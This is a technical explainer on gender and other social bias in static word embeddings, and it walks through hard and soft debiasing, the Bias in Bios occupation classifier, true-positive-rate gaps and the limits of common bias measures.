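# Debiasing word embeddings: what the methods remove, what remains, and how they change label distributions and classifiers

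## Word embeddings, the associations they carry, and the classifiers built on them

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, usually of 50 to 1,000 numbers. An algorithm computes these numbers from a large body of text, using only information about which words occur near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so a program with no other knowledge of English can treat *nurse* and *physician* as related. The vectors also reflect other regular associations in the text. In vectors trained on news articles, *nurse* is closer to *she* than to *he*, and *captain* is closer to *he*. Since 2016, researchers have proposed ways to weaken such associations by editing the vectors, a practice called debiasing. Evaluating these edits requires some geometry, one simple kind of classifier and some definitions of error.

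### How the vectors come out of text

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, trace the idea behind word embeddings to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with nearly the same meaning, such as *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, appear in the same contexts. The simplest way to use this observation is to count how often words occur near each other. In a Wikipedia corpus, *cherry* occurs near *pie* 442 times and near *computer* twice, while *digital* occurs near *pie* 5 times and near *computer* 1,670 times. Each word's counts form a vector, but it is as long as the vocabulary and mostly zeros. Most of the embeddings in the debiasing literature come from word2vec and GloVe, two methods that produce short, dense vectors.

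The main version of word2vec turns the problem into a guessing game. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, gave the recipe. Every word starts with two random vectors, one for its role as the target word (w) and one for its role as a neighbour (c). The algorithm slides a window along the text. From "tablespoon of apricot jam" it takes *apricot* and *jam* as a true pair, then draws a few random words, say *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, to make false pairs with *apricot*. It estimates the probability that a pair is true as

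σ(c·w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w)),

where c·w is the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Then it shifts the vectors slightly, so that c·w rises for the true pair and falls for the false ones. After a pass or several through billions of words, the guessing game has served its purpose and the target vectors are the embedding.

GloVe starts from counts over the whole corpus. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with *ice* and *steam*. In their corpus *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as likely. For *water*, which goes with both, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, the ratio is close to 1. The ratio therefore isolates what distinguishes the two words. To build such ratios into the vectors, GloVe fits

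wᵢ·w̃ₖ + bᵢ + b̃ₖ ≈ log Xᵢₖ,

where Xᵢₖ is the number of times word k occurs near word i, w̃ₖ is k's vector as a neighbour, and the b terms are adjustments for each word. The fit gives less weight to rare pairs, whose counts are noisy.

We can write that equation for *she* and for *he*, with *nurse* as the neighbour in both, and subtract the second from the first. Apart from a constant that accounts for how common *she* and *he* are overall, the difference vector *she* − *he* multiplied by the neighbour vector of *nurse* gives the logarithm of how many times likelier *nurse* is to appear near *she* than near *he*. The method's ordinary working therefore turns a gender association in the text into a direction in the space, and no separate fault in the algorithm is needed to explain it.

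Both methods produce static embeddings, so *bank* has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a financial institution. By 2026, most systems had replaced static embeddings with language models, which compute a new vector for each word in its context. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) released new GloVe vectors trained on text up to 2024. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, they write that static vectors are still useful in low-resource settings, in models that must use little compute, and in interpretability research. The August 2026 release of the standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), still has a chapter on embeddings, now in its volume on large language models. Researchers also apply the projection methods first tried on word vectors to the internal representations of language models.

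### Reading associations off the geometry

Two dimensions are enough to show how the measurements work. In this example, with invented positions, each word is an arrow from the centre of a circle of radius 1 to its rim. The word *she* is at (0.8, 0.6), on the right, and *he* is at (−0.8, 0.6), its mirror image on the left. The arrow for *nurse*, at (0.6, 0.8), leans right, and the arrow for *surgeon*, at (−0.28, 0.96), is nearly upright but leans left. A real embedding would have about 300 axes, none with an obvious meaning.

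The inner product of *nurse* and *surgeon* is 0.6 × (−0.28) + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.60. Longer arrows would give a larger number even at the same angle, so the usual measure of similarity divides by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Here every arrow has length 1, so the cosine is also 0.60.

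The vector from *he* to *she* is horizontal, and scaling it to length 1 gives g = (1, 0). This is the gender direction, the line along which paired words such as *he* and *she* differ. (For attributes other than gender, the general term is bias direction.) A perpendicular from the tip of *nurse* meets this line at 0.6, which is the inner product of *nurse* with g. This inner product is the word's projection on the direction, or its gender component. For *surgeon* it is −0.28. A word's cosine with *she* minus its cosine with *he* equals its gender component times 1.6, the distance between the two pronouns. For *nurse*, the cosines are 0.96 and 0, so the difference is 0.96. A word with a gender component of zero is equally similar to both pronouns.

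In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) ranked occupations by their projection onto the line from *he* to *she* in a word2vec embedding of Google News articles. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the *she* end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *philosopher* were near the *he* end. They also asked US crowd-workers how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The rank correlation between these ratings and the projections was 0.51, which they call strong but which looks more like moderate agreement. The correlation was higher, at 0.81, between the projections in the Google News vectors and those in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so the pattern does not come from one algorithm or one news archive.

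The vector for *nurse* lies closer to *female* than to *male*, even though, as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse" because writers mention what they find unusual. The vector reflects all the contexts in which *nurse* appears, so simple counts of adjacent words don't explain the association.

In a famous demonstration, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) reported in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* that the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, is closest to *queen*. The step from *man* to *woman* is roughly the same as the step from *king* to *queen*, so arithmetic can complete "man is to king as woman is to x". The same arithmetic on the Google News vectors completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with *homemaker*, and "father is to doctor as mother is to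 x" with *nurse*. Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the embedding to generate 150 pairs of words parallel to *she* and *he*. At least half of ten crowd-workers judged 72 of the pairs appropriate to gender, such as *queen* and *king*, and 29 to reflect a stereotype, such as *nurse* and *surgeon*.

Analogies are a poor way to measure bias, though. The standard search excludes the three words in the question, so it cannot return *doctor* for "man is to doctor as woman is to x", however close *doctor* is to the target point. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argued that the way researchers had implemented and used analogies exaggerated some biases and perhaps hid others. They accept that embeddings contain human biases. The projections on the gender direction are stronger evidence because they don't depend on which answers a search rule allows.

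### From word vectors to a predicted label

An association in a table of vectors affects nobody until some program uses the table. The program in most of the experiments is a text classifier that reads a short biography and predicts the person's occupation. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built one in the simplest way. It looks up the vector of each word in the biography and averages them into a single document vector x. For each occupation k it holds a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ, both learned from labelled examples, and computes a score

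sₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ.

The occupation with the highest score is the prediction. To turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, a common choice is the softmax, which divides e^(sₖ) by the sum of the same quantity over all occupations. (De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each occupation in this model, and used the softmax in a neural network that replaces the plain average with a weighted combination sensitive to word order.)

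Everything up to the scores is linear, so a word's effect on the label is easy to trace. A document's gender component is the average of its words' gender components. The score for *surgeon* includes this average multiplied by the projection of the *surgeon* weights on the gender direction. If that projection points towards *he*, the gender component of every female-associated word lowers the surgeon score slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much such signals matter by removing first names from the test biographies and swapping gendered words such as *he* and *she*. The averaged-embedding classifier changed its prediction for 12.2% of the biographies, compared with 5.5% for a classifier that used only the presence or absence of each word and 4.6% for the neural network.

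Their dataset, also called Bias in Bios, has become the usual benchmark. It contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, of which professor is the most common (118,400 biographies) and rapper the least (1,406). The researchers searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They took the occupation from that first sentence, withheld it from the classifier, and inferred gender from the pronouns in the text. Gender is therefore binary in the data, a simplification they acknowledge. The median biography contains 72 words and punctuation marks.

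The dataset table in Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, has its female and male column headings swapped, so it lists 17,263 male nurses and 1,738 female ones. With the headings corrected, 14.8% of surgeons are women, close to the 14.6% that De-Arteaga and colleagues report for their test portion. The counts by gender below use the corrected headings.

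### Priors, error rates and two standards of fairness

The class prior of a label is the share of all cases that have that label. In Bias in Bios, the class prior of surgeon is 3.4%. A group class prior is the same share within one group. For surgeons it is 1.1% among women and 5.4% among men, and for nurses it is 9.4% among women and 0.8% among men.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a prior with evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. For two labels A and B and a text x,

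P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(x | A) / P(x | B)].

The odds after reading the text equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the text is under A than under B. Suppose the subject of a biography is either a surgeon or a nurse, and its description of hospital work is three times as likely to appear in a surgeon's biography as in a nurse's. The dataset has 13,660 surgeons and 19,001 nurses, so the prior odds of surgeon are 0.72 and the odds after reading are 2.16, a 68% probability. Someone who knows the subject is a woman would start from 2,023 surgeons and 17,263 nurses, and the same text would give a 26% probability of surgeon. For a man, the probability would be 95%. The likelihood ratio is the same in all three calculations, so the results differ only because the prior odds differ.

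A linear classifier can imitate this shift. Under the softmax, the difference between two labels' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them, so a factor that multiplies the odds in Bayes' rule becomes a term added to the score difference. If gender can be inferred from the document vector, training can fit weights that raise the nurse score relative to the surgeon score for women and do the reverse for men, roughly as each group's class priors would. This tends to raise average accuracy but misclassify more female surgeons and male nurses.

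To measure the cost, researchers compare error rates between groups. Take an invented test of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with a classifier that labels each one "surgeon" or "other":

| | Surgeons labelled surgeon | Surgeons labelled other | Others labelled surgeon | Others labelled other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55 | 45 | 9 | 891 |
| Men | 284 | 116 | 12 | 588 |

The true positive rate is the share of actual surgeons that the classifier labels as surgeons. Here it is 55% for women (55 of 100) and 71% for men (284 of 400). The difference of 16 percentage points is the true positive rate gap (TPR gap). The false positive rate is the share of non-surgeons that the classifier labels as surgeons, which is 1% for women (9 of 900) and 2% for men (12 of 600).

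Equality of opportunity, a criterion that Prost and colleagues take from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, requires the two true positive rates to be equal. Demographic parity requires the classifier to output the label equally often for both groups, whatever the true labels are. In the table, it outputs "surgeon" for 6.4% of women and 29.6% of men. Closing the TPR gap would barely narrow this difference. If the classifier correctly labeled 71 of the 100 female surgeons, it would still label only 8% of women as surgeons, because 10% of the women in this example are surgeons, compared with 40% of the men. To reach 29.6%, it would also have to label as surgeons 225 of the 900 women who are not. The same predictions can therefore meet one standard and fail the other, so a report of "less bias" tells readers little unless it names the measure.

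Researchers treat each of the 28 occupations as a separate yes-or-no question. De-Arteaga and colleagues keep the sign of each gap, so a negative number means the classifier misses women more often than men. Prost and colleagues drop the sign and average over occupations, which gives a single figure but doesn't show which gender the classifier misses more often.

In Bias in Bios, De-Arteaga and colleagues' word-presence classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have started from a pool with a smaller share of women than the real one. Across occupations, the signed gender gap in the averaged-embedding classifier had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of women in the occupation. When the researchers deleted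 first names and gendered pronouns from the biographies, the gaps shrank, but the correlation only fell to 0.71. The remaining words still indicated gender. A neural network trained to predict gender from the stripped text was right 68.2% of the time on a sample balanced by gender and occupation, where guessing would be right half the time. The words it relied on most included *women*, *husband* and *mother*.

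## Hard and soft debiasing, step by step

Hard and soft debiasing edit the table of word vectors before anyone trains a classifier on it. They leave the text unchanged, unlike deleting names and pronouns from a biography, which changes the text but not the vectors of the remaining words. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed both methods in 2016. They credit Ben Schmidt with an earlier, simpler method, published online in 2015, which removed a separate direction for every pair of gendered words. They wanted a more selective method that would make a neutral word such as *nurse* equally close to *he* and *she*, but keep the difference that defines *mother* and *father* and preserve similarities unrelated to gender. Both methods therefore require identifying which part of the vector space represents gender and which words should keep their gender differences.

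### Finding the gender direction

A single pair of words gives only a rough estimate of the gender direction. *Man* can also mean humanity, and it is a verb in "man the station" and an exclamation in "oh man!". *Grandfather* is a verb in "to grandfather a regulation". Word counts from any finite corpus are also noisy. The vector from *man* to *woman* is therefore not parallel to the vector from *he* to *she*, so Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs: *she–he*, *her–his*, *woman–man*, *Mary–John*, *herself–himself*, *daughter–son*, *mother–father*, *gal–guy*, *girl–boy* and *female–male*.

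They checked each pair against human judgement. Crowd-workers listed words they considered gendered by definition, and the researchers kept the 50 most frequent female suggestions and the 50 most frequent male ones. They then classified each word as female or male by which word in the pair it was closer to. This matched the crowd's label for 92% of the words with *she* and *he*, and for 75% with *Mary* and *John*. On a second list, of words the crowd considered stereotypically female or male, *she* and *he* matched 89%. So the pairs predict gender, but they predict stereotypes nearly as well as definitions.

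To extract one direction from the ten pairs, the method first centres each pair. For a pair x and y with midpoint μ = (x + y)/2, it subtracts μ from both words, which gives

x − μ = (x − y)/2 and y − μ = −(x − y)/2.

Whatever *mother* and *father* share, such as parenthood, disappears in the subtraction, and only their difference remains. The method then finds the top principal component of the twenty centred vectors, which is the line along which they spread out most. In symbols, it is the vector g of length 1 that makes

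Σᵢ (g·(xᵢ − yᵢ))²

as large as possible. This g is the gender direction.

The 2016 text describes the calculation slightly differently, as a principal component analysis of the ten difference vectors. The documentation of Responsibly, an independent Python implementation, points out that the original code centres each pair instead. The discrepancy matters because a standard principal component analysis first subtracts the mean of its data. The mean of ten differences, each running from a male word to a female one, is close to the gender direction, so subtracting it would remove most of what the analysis is meant to find. Centring each pair gives two opposite vectors, so the mean is already zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

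In the Google News embedding, the top component accounts for most of the variation among the ten pair differences, far more than any other component and far more than it would for ten random vectors. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, report a somewhat lower share of about 48%, with nearly 80% in the first five components and over 93% in the first ten. Responsibly stops if the share is below half, so it would have rejected that direction. The method also works with a subspace B of several directions, but the extra directions appear to add little. When Kresin and colleagues removed components one by one from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors, the average projection of neutral words on the gender direction fell to nearly zero after the first removal. Each further removal moved the vectors more and generally changed more of their nearest neighbours.

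According to *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Vargas and Cotterell tried a non-linear version of the method in 2020, which let the gender subspace curve, and found no improvement over the linear version.

With g in hand, Bolukbasi and colleagues define the direct bias of an embedding as

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ_{w∈N} |cos(w, g)|^c,

where N is a set of words that ought to be neutral and |N| is their number. The exponent c sets the strictness. At c = 0 any word with the slightest gender component counts as fully biased, which might suit an application where even a tiny preference is unacceptable. At c = 1 the formula is the average size of the gender component, ignoring its sign. For 327 occupation words in the Google News embedding, direct bias at c = 1 is 0.08.

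Bolukbasi and colleagues take that value as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but it is modest compared with chance. In 300 dimensions, a vector pointing in a random direction has an average absolute cosine with g of about √(2/(300π)) = 0.046, so the occupations average about 1.7 times the chance level. However, the average hides the most extreme values, which belong to the stereotyped occupations.

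### Choosing the words that should be neutral

Gender-specific words are far fewer than neutral ones, so it is easier to list them and treat all other words as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues started from 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases in the Google News embedding. They looked up each one in WordNet, a dictionary database, and kept those whose definition contained a word such as *female*, *man*, *sister* or *husband*. Then they checked the results by hand. For example, they removed *mating* because its definition mentions a male and a female but the word applies to both.

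When in doubt, they classified a word as neutral. They treated all clothing words as neutral because people of every gender wear every type of clothing. The final list has 218 gender-specific words. Most are obvious (*he*, *mother*, *king*), but it also includes *beard*, *lion*, *ballerina*, *obstetrics* and *feminism*. They acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective and should ideally suit the application.

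Some applications would need a different list. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) gives *beard* and *bikini* as words whose gender association is worth keeping, for instance in a product recommendation system. The 2016 rules keep the gender component of *beard* but are supposed to remove it from *bikini* because bikinis are clothing.

The full Google News embedding has 3 million entries, too many to sort by hand. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary and as wide a margin as possible, on the 26,377 words and applied it to the rest of the vocabulary. This expanded the list of gender-specific words from the original 218 to 6,449, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and all other words count as neutral.

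The classifier's accuracy was well over 99%, but a rule that called every word neutral would be right 99.2% of the time, because only 218 of the 26,377 training words are gender-specific. The F-score is more informative because it combines the share of flagged words that are gender-specific with the share of gender-specific words that the classifier flags. It was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the automatic part of the list contains many mistakes. Neutral words wrongly included in the list are not debiased, and gender-specific words missing from it lose their gender component.

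The list is also hard to reproduce. The version Bolukbasi and colleagues released with their code has 1,441 words instead of 6,449. Varma, Polanco and two other students at Carleton College repeated the procedure for a poster, *Debiasing Gender Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, and obtained 5,721 words. Only 2,712 of these were on the original list, which has 6,693 words according to the poster. Both lists contained nonsense, such as "Senate_Permanent_Subcommittee" in the original and "guh" in the replication. Two people who run "hard debiasing" on the same embedding may therefore be editing different sets of words.

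### Neutralizing and equalizing

Hard debiasing has two operations. The first, neutralizing, applies to every neutral word. If w_B is the part of the vector w that lies along the gender direction, so that w_B = (w·g)g, then the new vector is

w := (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖.

The numerator subtracts the gender component, and dividing by the denominator stretches the result back to length 1. The stretch is about 0.3% for a typical occupation, with a gender component of 0.08, and 15% for a word with a component of 0.5.

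After this step *nurse* has no gender component, but it may still be closer to *she* than to *he*. The two pronouns also differ in directions other than g, because g is a compromise among ten pairs and matches none of them exactly. Hard debiasing therefore also equalizes pairs such as *he* and *she* or *grandmother* and *grandfather*. For a set E of such words, let μ be the average of their vectors, μ_B the part of that average along the gender direction, and ν = μ − μ_B the rest. Each word w in the set becomes

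w := ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖.

All words in the set now share the same vector ν outside the gender direction. For a pair, the fraction at the end is +g for one word and −g for the other, and the square root scales it so that each word's full vector has length 1. Each neutral word is then equally distant from both words in the pair.

Subtracting μ_B, which is again a centring step, is essential. In the Google News embedding, *male* and *female* both have a gender component that leans towards *she*, though *female* leans further. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the reason. Suppose the two components are 0.1 and 0.3. If the formula rescaled them without centring, both components would become the same positive multiple of g, and *male* and *female* would have identical vectors. Subtracting their average of 0.2 first leaves −0.1 and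 +0.1, so the two words end up on opposite sides of zero.

A neutralized word w has the same inner product with both words of any equalized pair e₁ and e₂. The difference e₁ − e₂ lies entirely along g, and w has no component along g, so w·(e₁ − e₂) = 0 and therefore w·e₁ = w·e₂. Because all vectors have length 1, ‖w − e‖² = 2 − 2w·e, so w is also equally distant from e₁ and e₂.

Equalizing can remove useful distinctions along with biased ones. The phrase "to grandfather a regulation" is common and "to grandmother a regulation" is not, a difference that is useful to a language model. After equalization, *grandfather* and *grandmother* are equally close to *regulation*, and the difference is lost. *Babysit*, which is much closer to *grandmother* in the original embedding, also becomes equally close to both words, as the method intends.

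An example with invented three-dimensional vectors shows both operations. The gender direction is g = (1, 0, 0), so the first number in each vector is its gender component.

| Word | Before | After | Cosine with *he* / *she*, before | Cosine with *he* / *she*, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) | (0, 0.577, 0.816) | 0.20 / 0.97 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| receptionist | (0.4, 0.6, 0.693) | (0, 0.655, 0.756) | 0.27 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
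| engineer | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.707) | (0, −0.577, 0.816) | 0.80 / 0.17 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| he | (−0.7, 0.1, 0.707) | (−0.619, 0.2, 0.760) | | |
| she | (0.5, 0.3, 0.812) | (0.619, 0.2, 0.760) | | |

For *nurse*, subtracting the gender component leaves (0, 0.5, 0.707), and dividing this by its length, 0.866, gives the new vector. For the pronouns, the average is μ = (−0.1, 0.2, 0.760). Removing its component along g, −0.1, leaves ν = (0, 0.2, 0.760), so √(1 − ‖ν‖²) = 0.619. The centred gender components are −0.6 for *he* and +0.6 for *she*, so the new gender components are −0.619 and +0.619.

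If we stopped after neutralizing, *nurse* would have a cosine of 0.64 with the old *he* and 0.84 with the old *she*. It would still look female, because the old *she* has more of the second and third coordinates that *nurse* is made of. Only after equalizing are both cosines 0.74. (*Nurse* and *receptionist* remain almost on top of each other throughout.)

### Soft debiasing

Where hard debiasing sorts words into groups and treats each group differently, soft debiasing looks for a single linear map, a 300 by 300 matrix T, and applies it to the whole vocabulary. Let W be the matrix whose columns are all the word vectors, N the matrix of neutral word vectors, and B the gender direction as a column. Bolukbasi and colleagues choose the T that minimizes

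‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖².

Here ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix. WᵀW contains the inner products between all the word vectors, so the left-hand term measures how much the map changes the similarities between words. The right-hand term adds up the squared inner products between the neutral words and the gender direction after the map has moved both. The number λ sets the relative weight of preserving similarities and reducing bias. Finally, the method rescales every new vector to length 1.

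The unknown T appears in the objective only through the product TᵀT. Writing X = TᵀT turns the problem into

minimize ‖WᵀXW − WᵀW‖² + λ‖NᵀXB‖², subject to X ⪰ 0.

The condition X ⪰ 0 (positive semidefinite) means that vᵀXv is never negative for any vector v. X can be factored as TᵀT exactly when this condition holds. A problem of this type is called a semidefinite program. Every local minimum is also a global minimum, which makes it much easier to solve than the original problem in T.

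Its size is still a difficulty. With 400,000 words, WᵀXW has 400,000 rows and as many columns, or 160 billion entries. The singular value decomposition, a standard factorization, writes W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change the sum of squares, so V drops out:

‖Wᵀ(X − I)W‖² = ‖VΣUᵀ(X − I)UΣVᵀ‖² = ‖ΣUᵀ(X − I)UΣ‖².

The matrix on the right is only 300 by 300. The similarity term now depends on the vocabulary only through U and Σ, which need to be computed only once.

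To see what λ does, consider only maps that multiply the gender component by a factor s between 0 and 1 and leave everything else alone. Then X = I − (1 − s²)ggᵀ. Let a be the sum of the squared gender components of all words, and b the same sum over neutral words. The similarity term becomes (1 − s²)²a² and the bias term becomes λs⁴b. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives

s² = a² / (a² + λb).

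In the five-word example, a = 1.40 and b = 0.66. The table shows s for several values of λ, both for this vocabulary and for one with a thousand copies of each word.

| λ | s, five words | s, a thousand copies of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The same λ that halves the gender component in a tiny vocabulary does almost nothing in a large one, because the similarity term sums over pairs of words while the bias term sums over single words. Copying the vocabulary k times multiplies the similarity term by k² and the bias term by k, so λ has to grow k-fold to produce the same map. This holds for any T, including those outside the simplified family.

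Bolukbasi and colleagues used λ = 0.2, which is a very weak setting for the objective as printed. Leaving the embedding unchanged gives an objective value of λb, so the minimum can't be higher than that. If the 26,377 words have a typical gender component of 0.1, then b is about 264 and λb about 53. The similarity term has nearly 700 million entries, so the best map can change the typical inner product by less than 0.0003 before the final rescaling. Actual software may scale the terms differently from the published formula. The scripts that Bolukbasi and colleagues released cover only hard debiasing, so they don't show how the 2016 experiments scaled the terms. A reported λ is therefore hard to interpret without the vocabulary and code used.

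Soft debiasing also exempts no words. The neutral words determine the best T, but T then acts on *he*, *she*, *king* and *queen* as well. In the five-word example with λ = 10, after rescaling, the gender component of *nurse* falls from 0.5 to 0.27 and that of *he* shrinks from −0.7 to −0.42. As λ grows, s approaches zero for every word.

The 2016 paper wrongly describes soft debiasing in the limit of large λ as exactly equivalent to hard debiasing. Once the neutral words span the space, the bias term vanishes only if T maps g to zero, which also removes the gender component of the pronouns. Hard debiasing keeps *he* and *she* apart along g and aligns them in all other directions. Soft debiasing in the limit does neither, and comes close to what later work calls strong debiasing, which neutralizes every word. In the example, *nurse* would then have a cosine of 0.89 with *he* and 0.97 with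 *she*.

Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, offer a more predictable way to adjust the strength of debiasing. Where hard debiasing subtracts w_B, they subtract θw_B, with θ running from 0 (no change) to 1 (full neutralizing). The fraction removed then doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary, and gendered words are excluded from the subtraction. Users can set a different θ for each category of words. Sugino and Itoh tested this on vectors from the Japanese Wikipedia, sorting words into five categories taken from a news corpus, and found that debiasing disturbed some categories much more than others.

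### What the 2016 tests found

Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their analogy experiment with 150 pairs from the edited vectors. In the original embedding, 19% of the pairs reflected a stereotype according to most workers, compared with 6% after hard debiasing. The number of gender-appropriate pairs stayed about the same. The analogy "he is to doctor as she is to x" returned *nurse* before hard debiasing and *physician* after it. Soft debiasing reduced stereotypes less.

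In absolute numbers, this is a drop from 29 pairs to 9. The paper defines a majority as five or more of the ten workers, but its published ratings give these counts only with a threshold of six. With a threshold of five, the counts are 38 and 13. The reduction is about two-thirds with either threshold.

Much of it follows from the construction. Once *he* and *she* are equalized, the difference between their vectors lies exactly along g. The difference between two neutralized words has no component along g, so their score as an analogy is zero. A pair such as *nurse* and *surgeon* cannot appear on the list, however close *nurse* remains to other stereotypically female jobs. Only pairs with at least one exempt word can have a nonzero score. Each of the nine surviving stereotypes, which include *hostess* and *bartender*, *ballerina* and *dancer*, and *maid* and *housekeeper*, contains an exempt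 word from the list of 218. The 6% therefore depends at least as much on which words the researchers put on that list as on how stereotyped the rest of the embedding still is.

Direct bias is even less informative as a test of success, because it averages the quantity that neutralizing sets to zero. Responsibly gives 0.073 for the Google News vectors before hard debiasing and 0.000000002 afterwards. Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) obtained the same kind of result in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. They rightly warn that this result is expected and does not show that all bias is gone.

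To check that the embedding was still useful, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran three standard benchmarks. Two compare the similarity of word vectors with human similarity ratings, and the third consists of analogy questions. Higher scores are better on all three.

| | Similarity (RG) | Similarity (WS) | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
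| Soft debiasing | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

Scores on the full vocabulary of 3 million entries also changed by less than one point, so hard debiasing does not damage the embedding in general. But a gender component of 0.08 makes up only 0.6% of a vector's squared length, and removing it would hardly change scores on benchmarks that cover all sorts of words. These benchmarks can't rule out damage to the few words with large gender components, which are the words debiasing is meant to change.

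### More than two groups, and learned maps

Race and religion have no single pair of opposites. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended the method by replacing pairs with larger defining sets, with one word for each group. For each set Dᵢ they compute the mean μᵢ, subtract it from every word in the set, pool the centred vectors from all sets and take the first k principal components as the bias subspace:

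B = the first k components of PCA( ⋃ᵢ {w − μᵢ : w ∈ Dᵢ} ).

With two words per set, this is the original method. With three, the centred vectors of a set add up to zero and so lie in a plane, which makes two dimensions the natural choice for the subspace. Neutralizing then subtracts a word's projection onto the whole subspace, and the equalizing formula stays the same. A neutral word is still equally close to every word in an equalized set.

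The number k must be chosen carefully because if k = 1, the fraction in the equalizing formula can only be +g or −g. At least two of any three words equalized together would then receive identical vectors, so two religions or two ethnic groups would become the same point. Manzini and colleagues also note that with two genders, the ends of the bias direction correspond to extreme male and female words, but with several groups, one can measure the size of a word's bias component without being able to identify an extreme for each group.

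They trained word2vec vectors on about 56 million sentences by US users of Reddit and drew the word lists for race and religion from US studies of stereotypes. To measure the result, they introduced mean average cosine similarity (MAC). Despite its name, MAC averages cosine distances, 1 − cos(u, v), between group words such as *church*, *synagogue* and *mosque* and attribute words such as *violent*. A score of 1 means the average cosine similarity between the group words and the attributes is 0.

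| | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All the scores moved towards 1, and all the changes were statistically significant, but the measure is weak. It does not compare the groups with each other, so an embedding could associate *violent* with only one religion and still have a high average. A table of random vectors would score about 1. Soft debiasing at λ = 0.2 also outperformed hard debiasing for gender and race, which is odd because the printed objective permits little change at that setting with a large vocabulary. The most likely explanation is that the implementation differs from the formula.

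Random vectors can pass a bias test, so debiasing results also need evidence that the embedding still works. Manzini and colleagues tested their debiased embeddings on labelling parts of speech, finding names and splitting sentences into phrases. Most changes were small, and they consider many of them statistically doubtful. The largest loss was about 3.5 points in part-of-speech tagging after hard debiasing for religion. Some of the gains can't be right as labelled, because adding them to the original scores gives more than the maximum of 1.

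The approach depends heavily on finding good defining words. Dwyer and colleagues applied hard debiasing to six embeddings and six characteristics, including age, region, disability and socioeconomic background. For gender, the most biased words in one embedding were plausible, such as *colonel* and *ballerina*. In other cases the most biased words seemed unrelated to the characteristic, and the researchers suspect that the bias direction was poorly defined or the embedding unsuitable. Subtracting such a direction removes something other than the intended association. In their analogy tests, hard debiasing did not appear to remove the biases and sometimes made them worse.

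Other methods for several groups give the user more control. *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* (2020) introduced SoftWEAT, which shifts chosen sets of words by an adjustable amount and preserves the relationships within each set. The paper compared SoftWEAT with conceptor debiasing and found that neither outperformed the other. *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* (2020) explains that conceptor debiasing dampens the bias directions with a matrix and can combine the matrices for several attributes.

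More recent versions learn the map with a neural network. *From Prejudice to Parity* (Rakshit, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepSoftDebias, which replaces the matrix T with a network of one to three residual blocks (layers that add a correction to their input). The researchers applied it to word vectors extracted from language models. For gender in BERT-large, MAC was 0.343 before debiasing, 0.734 after linear soft debiasing and 0.917 after DeepSoftDebias. For Gemma-7b, the linear map lowered MAC from 0.540 to 0.160, while the network raised it to 0.908.

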